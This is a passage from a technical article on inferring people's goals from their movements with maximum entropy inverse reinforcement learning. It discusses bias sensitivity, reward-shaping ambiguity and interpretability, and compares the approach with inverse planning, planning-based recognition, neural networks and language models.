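The planning model did better early on in three of the worlds and worse later in all four, even though it had generated the inefficient trajectories itself. Without the aid, the Boltzmann model did no better than chance in the maze because it never finished calculating values. Much of the planning model's practical advantage is therefore speed, since it extends a plan only when the person's actions require it. Three quarters of the way through trajectories from five real people, the planning model's top choice was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. The study gives no Boltzmann figures for the same people, so we can't tell which assumption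 fits their behaviour better.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) extends the approach to robots that learn from a few demonstrations. It represents goals as short programs instead of options on a list, and allows for limited planning in both the choice of steps and the movements that carry them out.

### Systematic biases

Random errors tend to cancel over a long walk, but errors in a consistent direction add up. Suppose the kitchen is on the left, and the model treats each move to the left as twice as probable for someone going there as for someone going to the bedroom. If the woman always keeps left out of habit, six moves to the left give the kitchen odds of 64 to 1 on every trip, including her trips to the bedroom. Adding a feature for the left side of the hallway would fix this bias, because the learned weight would make those moves probable for both rooms.

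Most research on such biases studies how far they distort the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transitions can leave the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which they regard as very large. Their distance ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

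This can happen with the discount factor. If a person discounts by γ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′ doesn't change their behaviour, for any function Φ of the state. The bonus for walking north was an example with γ = 1. If the person's discount factor differs slightly from the assumed one, the added terms no longer cancel exactly. The remainder is the difference between the two factors multiplied by Φ, so it can be large even when the difference is small, because Φ can be as large as we like.

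They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose the woman passes the table on the left 50.1 per cent of the time. At β = 1, this implies that left is better by 0.004. If the figure were 49.9 per cent, it would imply that right is better.

That second result has little effect on a goal forecast. Whether the probability of going left is 0.501 or 0.499, the likelihood of her walk is almost the same, and so is the posterior. More generally, if the model gets every step's probability right to within a factor of 1 + δ for both goals, the log-odds after t steps are wrong by at most 2t log(1 + δ). With errors of 5 per cent over a walk of 20 steps, the odds are wrong by at most a factor of about seven.

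The result about discounting and transitions matters more when the surroundings change, because rewards that used to fit equally well may then predict different behavior. But a forecaster with fixed weights chooses only among a few goals, not among all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that some of their negative results may disappear when the set of possible rewards is restricted. Those results still apply to the learned weights unless the features restrict the weights enough.

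Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny bias that causes a huge error, but only by altering behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. If the log probability of each action curves downwards in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c, they prove that:

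expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence is the average log ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. Under this condition, a more accurate model of people gives a stronger guarantee on the accuracy of the inferred reward.

One of their experiments is close to goal inference. In the video game Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the pad's horizontal position had to be inferred from the play. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed skilled play would presumably place the pad too close to where they crashed. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then mixed it in increasing proportions into a model of near-perfect play. The error in the inferred position fell steadily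 as the assumed model became more like the players.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition on curvature is hard to interpret, and that two sets of parameters can be close in ordinary distance even when their rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The second objection is weaker when the goals are places on a map. If the parameter is the position of a landing pad, for example, a small error still gives a position close to the true one.

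*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person's behaviour reflects a slightly wrong idea of the task, the resulting error remains however many demonstrations the system receives. Treating every bias as noise does not help either. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person picks a small nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the person doesn't value the larger reward much.

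Skalse and Abate describe an obstacle to learning people's biases along with their rewards, which Armstrong and Mindermann identified in 2018. If a learner favours simple explanations overall, the same behaviour always has degenerate explanations that fit equally well but get both the reward and the bias wrong. People who are still learning a task are also difficult to model because their behaviour changes as they improve. Earlier models of human error left out this case by assuming a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses it.

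Goal forecasts are easier to check than inferred rewards because we can see which room the woman enters at the end of a trip, but we can't observe her reward function. A system can therefore compare several values of β, switching rates or planning models on her past trips and keep the one that gave the highest probability to the rooms she entered.

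## In what sense are the inferences interpretable?

People can mean four things when they call a forecast like this interpretable: that the variables have plain meanings, such as "holding a mug"; that we can trace each change in the forecast to something the person did; that the weights show what the person cares about; or that we can use the model to work out what would happen if something were different. The maximum entropy method makes changes in the forecast easy to trace, but it is much less reliable for inferring motives.

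### What the variables mean

Anyone can print one of DARKO's states, such as "at the desk, holding a mug", and compare it with the video. This check matters because an image classifier identifies the held objects, and nobody can tell why it outputs "mug" and not "book". If the classifier mistakes a book for a mug, "the kitchen became more likely because she took a mug" still correctly describes the calculation, even though she took a book.

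The word "goal" can also mislead, because here it means only the place where a person stops. A trip to make coffee and a trip to look for keys can have the same goal.

The reward weights are harder to interpret than the states. Three of them multiply the coordinates of her position, which depend on the map's origin. Suppose the weight on metres east is −0.1. Moving the origin 10 metres west then lowers the reward of every step by 1. Once she has made a stop, exactly one of the weights for the last place she stopped applies at every step, so raising all of those weights by 1 cancels the change completely. The weight for "last stopped in the office" therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of origin.

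### Tracing a change to an event

In a deterministic world, each step has a score for the kitchen over the bedroom:

[V_k(s′) − V_k(s)] − [V_b(s′) − V_b(s)]

Adding the scores to the prior log-odds gives the current log-odds. Suppose the woman starts at her desk, the kitchen has a prior of 0.4, and she can put the mug down anywhere. With invented numbers, her trip might look like this:

| Event | Change in kitchen's soft value | Change in bedroom's soft value | Score | Probability of kitchen |
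|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.40 |
| Takes the mug | +1.0 | −2.0 | +3.0 | 0.93 |
| Walks four steps down the hallway | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Turns towards the bedroom | −1.2 | +0.6 | −1.8 | 0.69 |

A program could turn the table into a short message: "You are probably going to the kitchen (69 per cent). Taking the mug multiplied the odds by 20. Your last turn divided them by 6." With more than two possible goals, the message has to name the goal that the kitchen is being compared with, because the same turn can raise the kitchen's odds against the bedroom and lower them against the bathroom.

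The message identifies the event but doesn't explain why it counts as evidence. Each soft value sums over a huge number of routes, so a fuller explanation might show the best route to each room with and without the mug. In DARKO, the link between mugs and kitchens could come from the recorded goals, the transition table or the weights.

The recurrent network that Rhinehart and Kitani trained on the same trajectories is harder to explain. Depending on the settings, it summarised the past in 8 to 64 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning. We can still compute the change in log-odds when the woman takes the mug, as we can for any program that gives probabilities at every step. But this change may depend on anything she did earlier in the trip, whereas the maximum entropy model's score depends only on her state before and after the event. We could rerun the network with the mug removed,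 but after training on about 40 trips it may respond unpredictably to an altered sequence.

Logistic regression is even easier to trace. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the entries in the current state, so taking the mug adds the same amount to them wherever she is. Someone who wanted only traceable forecasts could choose it despite its lower scores.

### Do such explanations help people?

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, built a program that explains goal forecasts with a similar score, the *weight of evidence*. The forecasts came from a recogniser that compares the observed moves with the best plan for each goal, without learning any rewards. With equal priors, the score after move i is:

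log [P(g|first i moves) / P(g′|first i moves)]

The score is a running total of the evidence, not the contribution of one move. In their example of an agent crossing a grid, the scores for the predicted goal over one rival after the fifth to eighth moves were 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85. To explain why it predicted this goal, the program picks the move with the highest score, which is the eighth. Subtracting the previous score from each gives contributions of 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16, so the fifth move did the most to separate the two goals.

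Three people then picked out the most important moves in 15 puzzles from Sokoban, a box-pushing game. They agreed fully with the program on "why this goal?" in 11 puzzles and on "why not that goal?" in 14. In one disagreement, the people chose the second move, where the player first turned away from the rival goals, and the program chose the last. Scores for single steps might have matched the people's choice better. But when the researchers showed them both explanations for the disputed puzzles, all three preferred the program's.

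A larger experiment, in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024), tested whether explanations improve decisions. Its 280 participants judged where ships were heading and whether to send the coast guard. One group saw no forecast, the second saw only the forecast, and the third saw the forecast and the evidence for it. The fourth saw all of this plus a counterfactual, which is what the ship would have done if it were going elsewhere.

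People who saw only the forecast judged the destinations less accurately than people who saw no forecast (p = 0.002). Adding the evidence made people more likely to accept wrong forecasts. Adding the counterfactual too reduced this problem and led to better judgements than the forecast alone. But the improvement over no forecast was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), and no version improved decisions about the coast guard. People found the two kinds of explanation about equally satisfying, so satisfaction didn't reliably indicate whether an explanation protected them from errors.

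The maximum entropy model can supply counterfactuals with little extra computation, because the policy π_b gives the probability of each action for someone going to the bedroom. In the mug example, the message could add: "If you were going to the bedroom, you would have left the mug 95 per cent of the time."

People can also misread explanations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to identify a game-playing agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. With one type of explanation, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. No published user study appears to have tested explanations based on the soft values of a maximum entropy model, so we can only guess from these related cases how much they would help.

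### Costs in seconds

The weights are easiest to interpret in the taxi model. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the learned costs of turns and road types in seconds, by setting the cost of interstate driving to match a speed of 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds per mile. If a hard left turn had a cost of 10 seconds, a route with one extra hard left would be exactly as probable as a route with 10 extra seconds of interstate driving. The model also adds 1.4 seconds for each road segment, so the cost of a route with 30 short segments is 28 seconds higher than that of a similar route with 10 long ones. Using seconds also removes the rationality coefficient β, because it multiplies every weight equally.

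Ziebart and colleagues say in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that their approach models the reasons for actions, not just the actions. It learns which trade-offs drivers make, but the weight it learns for left turns may combine waiting, danger and effort. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explicitly understand that a route is stressful, although it learns to imitate drivers who avoid stressful routes.

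Some of the individual costs are also arbitrary. The model counts every mile three times: by road type, by speed and by number of lanes. In the paper's example, the miles by road type add up to 5.6, as do the miles by speed and the miles by number of lanes. We could add 10 seconds per mile to every road type and subtract 10 from every speed band without changing the cost of any route. The routes can therefore show the difference in cost between a local road and an interstate with the same speed and lanes, but not the cost of either road type by itself. Among sets of costs that fit the routes equally well, the training method favours those with small weights.

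Fitting one set of weights to all 25 drivers makes it harder to interpret the weights as any one driver's preferences. In a separate survey of 21 students, nine disliked routes through unfamiliar areas, eight liked them and four didn't care. A shared weight for such a group could be close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that most of them didn't care.

A weight can also reflect a mistake in the map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. A model with a separate reward for each road learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. The unusual weight is useful for finding the map error, but it doesn't mean that drivers prefer gated roads.

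### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Perfect data would not settle the reward, and Cao and colleagues describe exactly what remains open. For any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v of the state, there is a reward that produces exactly that policy and has v as its soft value. With β at 1 and a discount factor of γ, it is:

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

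Setting v to zero everywhere leaves R(s,a) = log π(a|s), so the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that state. With this reward, a woman who doesn't care where she ends up but likes each step toward the kitchen would behave exactly like a woman who wants to reach the kitchen.

Economists have the same difficulty. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes earlier proofs that choice probabilities alone aren't enough to separate what people value now from how much they discount the future.

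Goal forecasts are partly protected from this ambiguity. The bonus for walking north, which left the forecast unchanged, was an example of *reward shaping*. In general, we take any function Φ of the state and change every reward to:

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path from s to g, the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward changes by Φ(g) − Φ(s). Every path between the two states changes by this same amount, so:

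Ṽ_g(s) = V_g(s) + Φ(g) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the value at the start from the value now gives:

Ṽ_g(s_t) − Ṽ_g(s_0) = V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0) + Φ(s_0) − Φ(s_t)

The term Φ(g) has dropped out. The remaining extra terms are the same for every goal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and the posterior over goals doesn't change. With discounting, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and we also need Φ to be zero at every goal.

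The one-way junction example shows how much the apparent motives can change. The table gives the original rewards and three shaped versions.

| | Original | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from S to J | −1 | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward from J to kitchen, either route | −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward from S to bedroom | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward from J to bedroom | −4 | −7 | −3 | 0 |
| Change in kitchen's soft value after stepping to J | +1.00 | −2.00 | 0 | +3.00 |
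| Change in bedroom's soft value | −2.05 | −5.05 | −3.05 | −0.05 |
| Score for kitchen over bedroom | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Probability of kitchen | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

In the original, every move takes effort. In A, she seems to like going to the junction and to hate leaving it. In B, she dislikes only the long way to the bedroom, and in C she dislikes only the step to the junction. She behaves the same way in all four cases.

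The change in the kitchen's soft value ranges from −2 to +3, so only its comparison with another goal has a fixed meaning. When explaining an inference, we should therefore report the score and not claim that a step brought her a certain amount "closer" to the kitchen.

The same ambiguity affects DARKO's weights. Let Φ be 5 whenever the woman is holding a mug and 0 otherwise. This adds 5 to the weight for taking a mug and subtracts 5 from the weight for putting one down, without changing any goal forecast. The forecasts depend on the sum of the two weights, so we can't infer from them whether she likes picking up mugs.

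One response is to choose the simplest of the equivalent rewards. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) searches for the Φ that makes the rewards as small as possible on average, so that a reader has fewer rewards to consider. In small grid worlds, this recovered something close to a simple reward that the researchers had disguised with shaping. But rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences remained noisy, probably because they contained real errors.

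The simplest reward may not be unique either. In the junction example, B and C each have one penalty of 3, the smallest possible total, but they suggest different motives. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly defines one representative of the equivalent rewards and proves how accurately a limited amount of data can recover it. This makes the estimate precise, but the choice of representative is still a convention.

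### What if something were different?

We can answer some "what if" questions using only the soft values. For example, if the woman had walked the same route without taking the mug, and her last turn had still scored −1.8, the probability that her goal was the kitchen would be 0.10 instead of 0.69.

Answers to questions about a changed environment depend more on the reward. But if someone blocks the direct way from S to the bedroom, all four sets of rewards in the table still give the same forecast, because removing a move doesn't affect the shaping of the other moves.

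Adding a move is different because the new move needs its own reward. Suppose a new passage from S to the kitchen has a true reward of −1. With the original rewards, the probability of the kitchen after a step to J is now 0.82. Someone who relied on B or C, where almost every move has a reward of 0, might give the passage a reward of 0 too. The probability would then be 0.93 with B and 0.66 with C.

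A model that computes rewards from features can set the reward for the passage from its length and surface. The taxi model can handle congestion in this way. Lowering the reward for the congested road makes other routes more probable, without changing the rewards for the other roads. The predictions depend on how good the features are, and they assume that the person knows about the change.

Observing people in more than one environment would help identify their reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if people with the same reward face two sufficiently different sets of transitions, or have different discount factors, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The proof applies only to rewards that depend on just the state and the action. Jenner and Gleave point out that if the reward can also depend on the next state, behaviour can't reveal shaping, whatever the transitions are.

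### Neural rewards

If the reward is a neural network, its internal weights no longer correspond to carpet or left turns. The Google Maps results show how much accuracy this can buy. These figures are for car trips, with maximum entropy training:

| Reward model | Exact route predicted | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 45.21% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 45.44% | 3.73 |
| Separate number for each road | 49.22% | 26.75 |
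| Neural network plus separate numbers | 50.07% | 2.89 |

The neural network alone barely improved the predicted routes. Most of the improvement came from the separate numbers, each of which refers to one identifiable road, although nobody could read all 360 million of them. But without the network, the model using those numbers assigned extremely low probabilities to the real routes, which would be a serious problem for inferring goals. Good probabilities required both parts, and the model that combines them is the hardest of the four to interpret.

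Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, try to avoid this trade-off by writing the reward as a computer program. A language model proposes programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that best explain the demonstrations. People can read and test the resulting code, which is an advantage over a neural network. The motives remain ambiguous, though, because programs for rewards B and C would each take one line and explain the woman's walks equally well.

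## How does it compare with other ways of inferring goals?

Any method that assigns probabilities to goals must measure how well the woman's actions fit each one. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning does this with rewards learned from past trips. Other methods use a cost function written by a researcher, plans found by a search program, or a neural network. This choice determines what someone has to supply before the first forecast.

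| Method | What measures the fit | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | Change in soft value under learned rewards | A map, features and past trips |
| Bayesian inverse planning | Noisy choices under assumed rewards | A map, the rewards and β |
| Planning-based goal recognition | Extra cost of the observed actions | A formal description of every action and its cost |
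| Neural posterior | A network trained on trajectories with known goals | Many recorded or simulated trajectories |
| Language model | General knowledge about what people do | A description or video, and usually a list of goals |

### Assuming the rewards

Bayesian inverse planning also uses Bayes' rule to infer goals, with a likelihood from a model of someone planning more or less rationally. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another's actions. The researcher chooses the rewards, for example a reward of −1 for every step, and usually assumes Boltzmann rationality.

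Assuming the step costs instead of learning them works from the first trip, because it needs no record of the woman's behaviour, but it can misread her habits. Suppose she can reach the kitchen in four steps across the living room, two of them on carpet, or in six steps through the hall, which is the only way to the bedroom. She enters the hall. If every step has a cost of 1, someone going to the kitchen would take the hall only 12 per cent of the time, so with equal priors on the two rooms, the probability that she is going to the kitchen falls to 0.11. But if her past trips show that each step on carpet has an extra cost of 2 for her, she would take the hall to the kitchen 88 per cent of the time, and the probability is 0.47.

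Learning preferences from data matters more the further people's preferences are from the obvious ones. For taxi drivers the difference was modest. Predestination, which assumed that drivers try to save time, predicted destinations about as well as the learned model once more than half of the trip was known.

Tests of inverse planning have mostly compared it with human observers. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) found that an early version matched adults' predictions in an experiment and reproduced several inferences that infants make. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) compared several versions with people's guesses, made during an action and in retrospect. As with the food-truck experiment, agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are correct, because the observers and the model may share a mistaken idea of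 how people behave.

### Comparing the costs of plans

Planning-based goal recognition grew out of research on automated planning. A programmer formally describes each action's required conditions, effects and penalty. Pouring coffee, for instance, might require a full pot and a mug within reach. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions with a low total penalty that achieves a given goal.

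Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner turned this into a probabilistic method in 2010. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, with cost c⁺, and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c⁻. The likelihood is then:

P(ξ|g) = exp(−βc⁺) / [exp(−βc⁺) + exp(−βc⁻)]

The maximum entropy likelihood is the total weight of the routes that begin with the observed trajectory, divided by the total weight of all routes. Ramírez and Geffner's formula has the same form but replaces each sum with its largest term.

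In the one-way junction example, the two methods agree. The lowest-cost route to the bedroom through J has a cost of 5 and the direct route has a cost of 2, so a person going there steps to J with probability exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + exp(−2)], or 0.047. Every route to the kitchen passes through J, so a person going there steps to J with probability 1, and the kitchen's posterior probability is 0.955, as before. The methods disagree when one side has many good routes. If nine routes to the kitchen ran through J and one equally short route avoided it, the maximum entropy likelihood of stepping to J would be 0.9, while the formula based on the lowest-cost plans would give 0.5.

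In 2017 Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina simplified the method for movement on a map. They showed that a program can rank the goals using only one difference for each: the cost of the best route to the goal from the present position minus the cost of the best route to it from the start. Reversing the sign gives the change in the *ordinary* value of the state, whereas our formula uses the change in soft value. At the junction, the ordinary values change by +1 for the kitchen and −2 for the bedroom, and the soft values by +1.00 and −2.05. The two approaches differ little when one route to each goal is much better than the rest.

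A planner doesn't have to compute a value for every state, which helps in tasks with many objects. But Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* that recognising goals this way is as hard as planning itself, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

Pereira and colleagues developed a faster alternative that counts *landmarks*, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. If making coffee has four landmarks and the woman has completed two, coffee scores 0.5. The method has to compute each goal's landmarks only once. However, the score isn't a probability, and it ignores how much effort her actions take.

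Gusmão and colleagues tested the landmark method on four standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. It identified the right goal in 45 per cent of cases when given a tenth of the actions, 69 per cent when given half and 99 per cent when given all of them, in under five seconds each. Those problems have exact rules and complete lists of goals, which a home lacks, and someone would have to describe every household action. The two approaches can still be combined, because a planner could use costs learned from the woman's past trips.

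### Neural rewards in a traffic predictor

*GoIRL* keeps the maximum entropy calculation and changes only where the rewards come from. It predicts a vehicle's movement over the next few seconds. A neural network takes in the lanes, drivable areas and recent movements of nearby traffic, and produces a reward for each cell of a 25-by-25 grid around the vehicle. The program then applies the soft Bellman equations with nine actions (moving to one of the eight neighbouring cells, or stopping). In training, it compares how often real vehicles entered each cell with how often its policy predicts they would, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

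The policy produces only rough routes. To make the final forecast, the program samples 600 of them, converts each into a smooth curve with a second network, and groups the curves into six or ten predictions. A prediction's probability depends on how many of the 600 samples it represents and on the output of a separate classifier.

On Argoverse, a collection of urban driving records, GoIRL received two seconds of movement and predicted the next three. The best of its six predicted paths ended an average of 1.17 metres from the vehicle's true position, compared with 1.19 metres for the best of the four other methods. Its lead was larger on nuScenes, where it predicted six seconds ahead. The best of its five most probable paths was off by an average of 0.86 metres, compared with 1.02 metres for the next-best method and 1.45 metres for an older inverse reinforcement learning predictor that represented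 the map as an image.

These errors don't take into account the probability the program gave its best path, which matters more for inferring goals. Argoverse measures this with the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best path and a lower score is better. Giving all six paths the same probability would score 0.694. GoIRL scored 0.623, so its probabilities were only somewhat more informative than equal ones. Without the sampled routes' contribution, it scored 0.631, so most of the improvement over equal probabilities came from the classifier.

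In the experiment most relevant to the case for reward models, the researchers marked part of a junction as undrivable to simulate a blocked road. GoIRL's predictions switched to the remaining routes, while those of a conventional predictor that also used drivable areas failed to adapt. We would expect this if the rewards carry over to new surroundings, but the researchers showed it only in selected examples and gave no accuracy figures for blocked roads.

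### Training a network to produce the posterior

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* goes further and avoids computing the likelihood at all. For a complete trajectory, its version of Bayes' rule is:

P(g|ξ) ∝ P(g) exp(R_g(ξ) − log Z_g)

The partition function Z_g corrects for how easy each goal is to reach, as the starting value does in our formula. Computing it for every possible goal is difficult for a robot with many joints, so the method trains a network q(g|ξ) to estimate the posterior directly.

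The training data come from a simulated robot, which repeatedly chooses a state that it has rarely visited, tries to reach it, and records the attempt. The goal of each recorded trajectory is therefore known, and training adjusts the network to maximise the average of log q(g|ξ). With enough practice and a flexible enough network, q approaches the true posterior over goals for a robot that behaves this way.

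The network accounts for Z_g without calculating it. If a robot crosses the same hallway on the way to every room, its trajectories will include many hallway states whatever its goal, so the network learns that those states are weak evidence of the goal. The paper proves that a rival method, which matches the states in a demonstration without this correction, can imitate the wrong behaviour even if it has learned the best policy for every reward.

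In the best-performing version, the network computes a factor for each step and multiplies the factors together, much as we add log-odds. In every environment tested, this version outperformed a network that took in the whole trajectory at once.

The experiments measured how well the program could imitate a demonstrator trained to reach goals in simulated tasks, such as walking on four legs or pushing an object with an arm. The program inferred each goal from one demonstration and then tried to reach it. Across 2,000 goals, it earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than the rival methods did. It could also imitate a simulated ant rewarded for running, jumping or flipping, once the definition of a goal included the body's height and speed.

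None of these experiments involved people. The demonstrators for the goal-reaching tasks had also learned by nearly the same algorithm as the imitator, so the model of behaviour was bound to fit them well. Forecasting where the woman is going would require building a simulated resident who moves as she does. The network would then be fast to run, but it would reproduce every mistake in the simulation, and it might need retraining if the furniture were moved.

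### Inverse planning against neural networks

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compared inverse planning with neural networks in a simulated town. Pedestrians walked to one of 24 places, such as a classroom, a café or a gym. Each pedestrian had stable preferences, and some wrongly believed that up to five of the places were closed.

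The inverse-planning model took its prior from each pedestrian's earlier destinations. Its likelihood for a step to point v on the way to goal g was proportional to exp(−β × distance from v to g). The simplest network received only the current path. The researchers' own network also received the pedestrian's earlier trips and estimated the pedestrian's beliefs and preferences. The table gives the percentage of walks on which each model's top choice of goal was right, for pedestrians who also appeared in the training data.

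| Path seen | Inverse planning | Network with beliefs and preferences | Network with path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2 | 31.7 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 34.8 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| 60% | 38.1 | 40.6 | 30.2 |
| 90% | 67.7 | 58.5 | 51.5 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 55.6 | 44.4 |

Inverse planning did best except in the middle of the walk, where the researchers' network was slightly ahead. The network's lead at the halfway point was about seven of the 480 test walks, which could easily be due to chance. For pedestrians who were new to the models, inverse planning was also ahead at the halfway point, by 40.4 per cent to 36.1 per cent. Always guessing the pedestrian's most frequent destination was right about 12 per cent of the time.

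The comparison strongly favoured inverse planning because the simulator made pedestrians follow nearly shortest paths with random deviations, which is close to what the likelihood assumes. The researchers also tuned β on other simulated walks. Doering and colleagues therefore treat inverse planning's score as an approximate upper limit. The networks had to learn how pedestrians move using only 2,040 walks. The gap at the end of the path is large partly because the networks average over all the steps, which dilutes the final one. The result shows how much a correct model of behaviour helps when data are scarce. Real pedestrians who window-shop or take scenic routes would fit the likelihood less well.

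The researchers designed their network so that users could ask "what if" questions. One part uses ten earlier trips to estimate how much the pedestrian likes each of the 24 places. Another compares those trips with five recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are open. For example, someone who often went to the gym but has stopped going may think it has closed. The final part predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path, so a user can change an estimate and see how the forecast changes.

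Changing the preferences worked well. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences halfway along the path with ones for a single activity, such as getting food, raised the probability of going to a place for that activity by an average of 34 percentage points. Changing the beliefs had much less effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have dropped to zero, because nobody in the simulator sets out for a place they believe is closed. An inverse-planning model with explicit beliefs would get this right automatically by removing the place from the pedestrian's possible goals.

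The network therefore has a variable called "belief" that doesn't work as a belief should. A version without it was about equally accurate. This may be partly because false beliefs were rare in the training data, since the network did use beliefs more when false ones were common. Training also required every pedestrian's true beliefs and preferences, which nobody has for real people.

It is also unclear whether organising the network this way makes it more accurate. In the main comparison under new patterns of false belief, it usually beat a similar network that learned from the same labels but didn't have to base its prediction on them. In a check that repeated the training five times, the less restricted network did better, with 25.3 per cent against 19.6 per cent.

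### Asking a language model

A language model has general knowledge about people's goals, so it can predict that someone with a mug may want coffee, even in a home it has no records of. DARKO needs data from a trip with a mug before it can make that prediction.

Gusmão and colleagues tested how well language models use such knowledge on the same four planning problems. Each model received the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and some of the actions, then gave every goal a probability. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied. Precision divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals tied for first place. Each cell gives accuracy, then precision, in per cent.

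| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 / 39 | 69 / 64 | 99 / 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 / 28 | 77 / 54 | 97 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 / 15 | 45 / 32 | 79 / 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 16 | 36 / 23 | 45 / 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 / 3 | 7 / 6 | 25 / 24 |

GPT-OSS, a model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method when evidence is scarce, but it does so by returning 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Its precision is lower than the landmark method's until it is given all the actions. GPT-4o hardly improves with more evidence. In Bayesian terms, it has a reasonable prior but barely updates it. Qwen often returned no usable answer.

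The models' explanations were a poor guide to their forecasts. GPT-4o sometimes called a block important when its probabilities did not reflect this, or said that no goal involved a particular block when several did. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the forecast. In a soft-value forecast, by contrast, the score for each step is part of the calculation.

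The test was harder than necessary because nobody told the models that actions might be missing from the record, and some responded that the sequence was impossible. The observed actions were a random sample from the whole plan, so "10 per cent seen" could include the last action, and the scores don't measure how early a model could recognise a goal. Newer models may well do better.

Inferring intentions from video is closer to the example of the woman in the hallway. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model on questions about people's intentions in short videos, such as why a man is pointing at a screen. The model chose the right answer from five options 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people. However, the options themselves make the answer much easier to guess. An older language model that received no video was right 52 per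 cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing.

Results were much weaker without the list. Rahimi and colleagues used one model to propose possible intentions and another to choose among them. They scored the answers by how closely the wording and meaning matched a reference answer. The two-stage system scored 18.9 out of 100 for wording and 34.7 for meaning, while a smaller model without special training scored 19.0 and 41.0. Matching words is a crude test, because "make coffee" and "get a hot drink" have no words in common. But scores also fell by a similar amount on WAGIBench, the smart-glasses benchmark from Veerabadran and colleagues, when models had to generate the goal instead of choosing it.

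### Language models inside Bayes' rule

Language models are good at suggesting goals but less reliable at weighing evidence, so it makes sense to use a separate program for the weighing. Ghose and colleagues already used a language model to propose dishes that someone might be cooking. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* divides the work this way for robots that learn a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes goals as short programs, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner then tests how rational the demonstration would be for each proposed goal, and the vision-language model uses the results to suggest better ones.

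The planner's calculation closely resembles ours. For each possible plan, it samples many ways of carrying out the movements and computes:

F = −(1/β) log Z

Z is the average of exp(−β × cost) over the samples, counting failed attempts as zero. Apart from its sign and scale, F is a soft value estimated by sampling, so it favours plans that can succeed in many low-cost ways. The planner also considers plans the person did not use, because a detour suggests an extra purpose only if a more direct plan was available.

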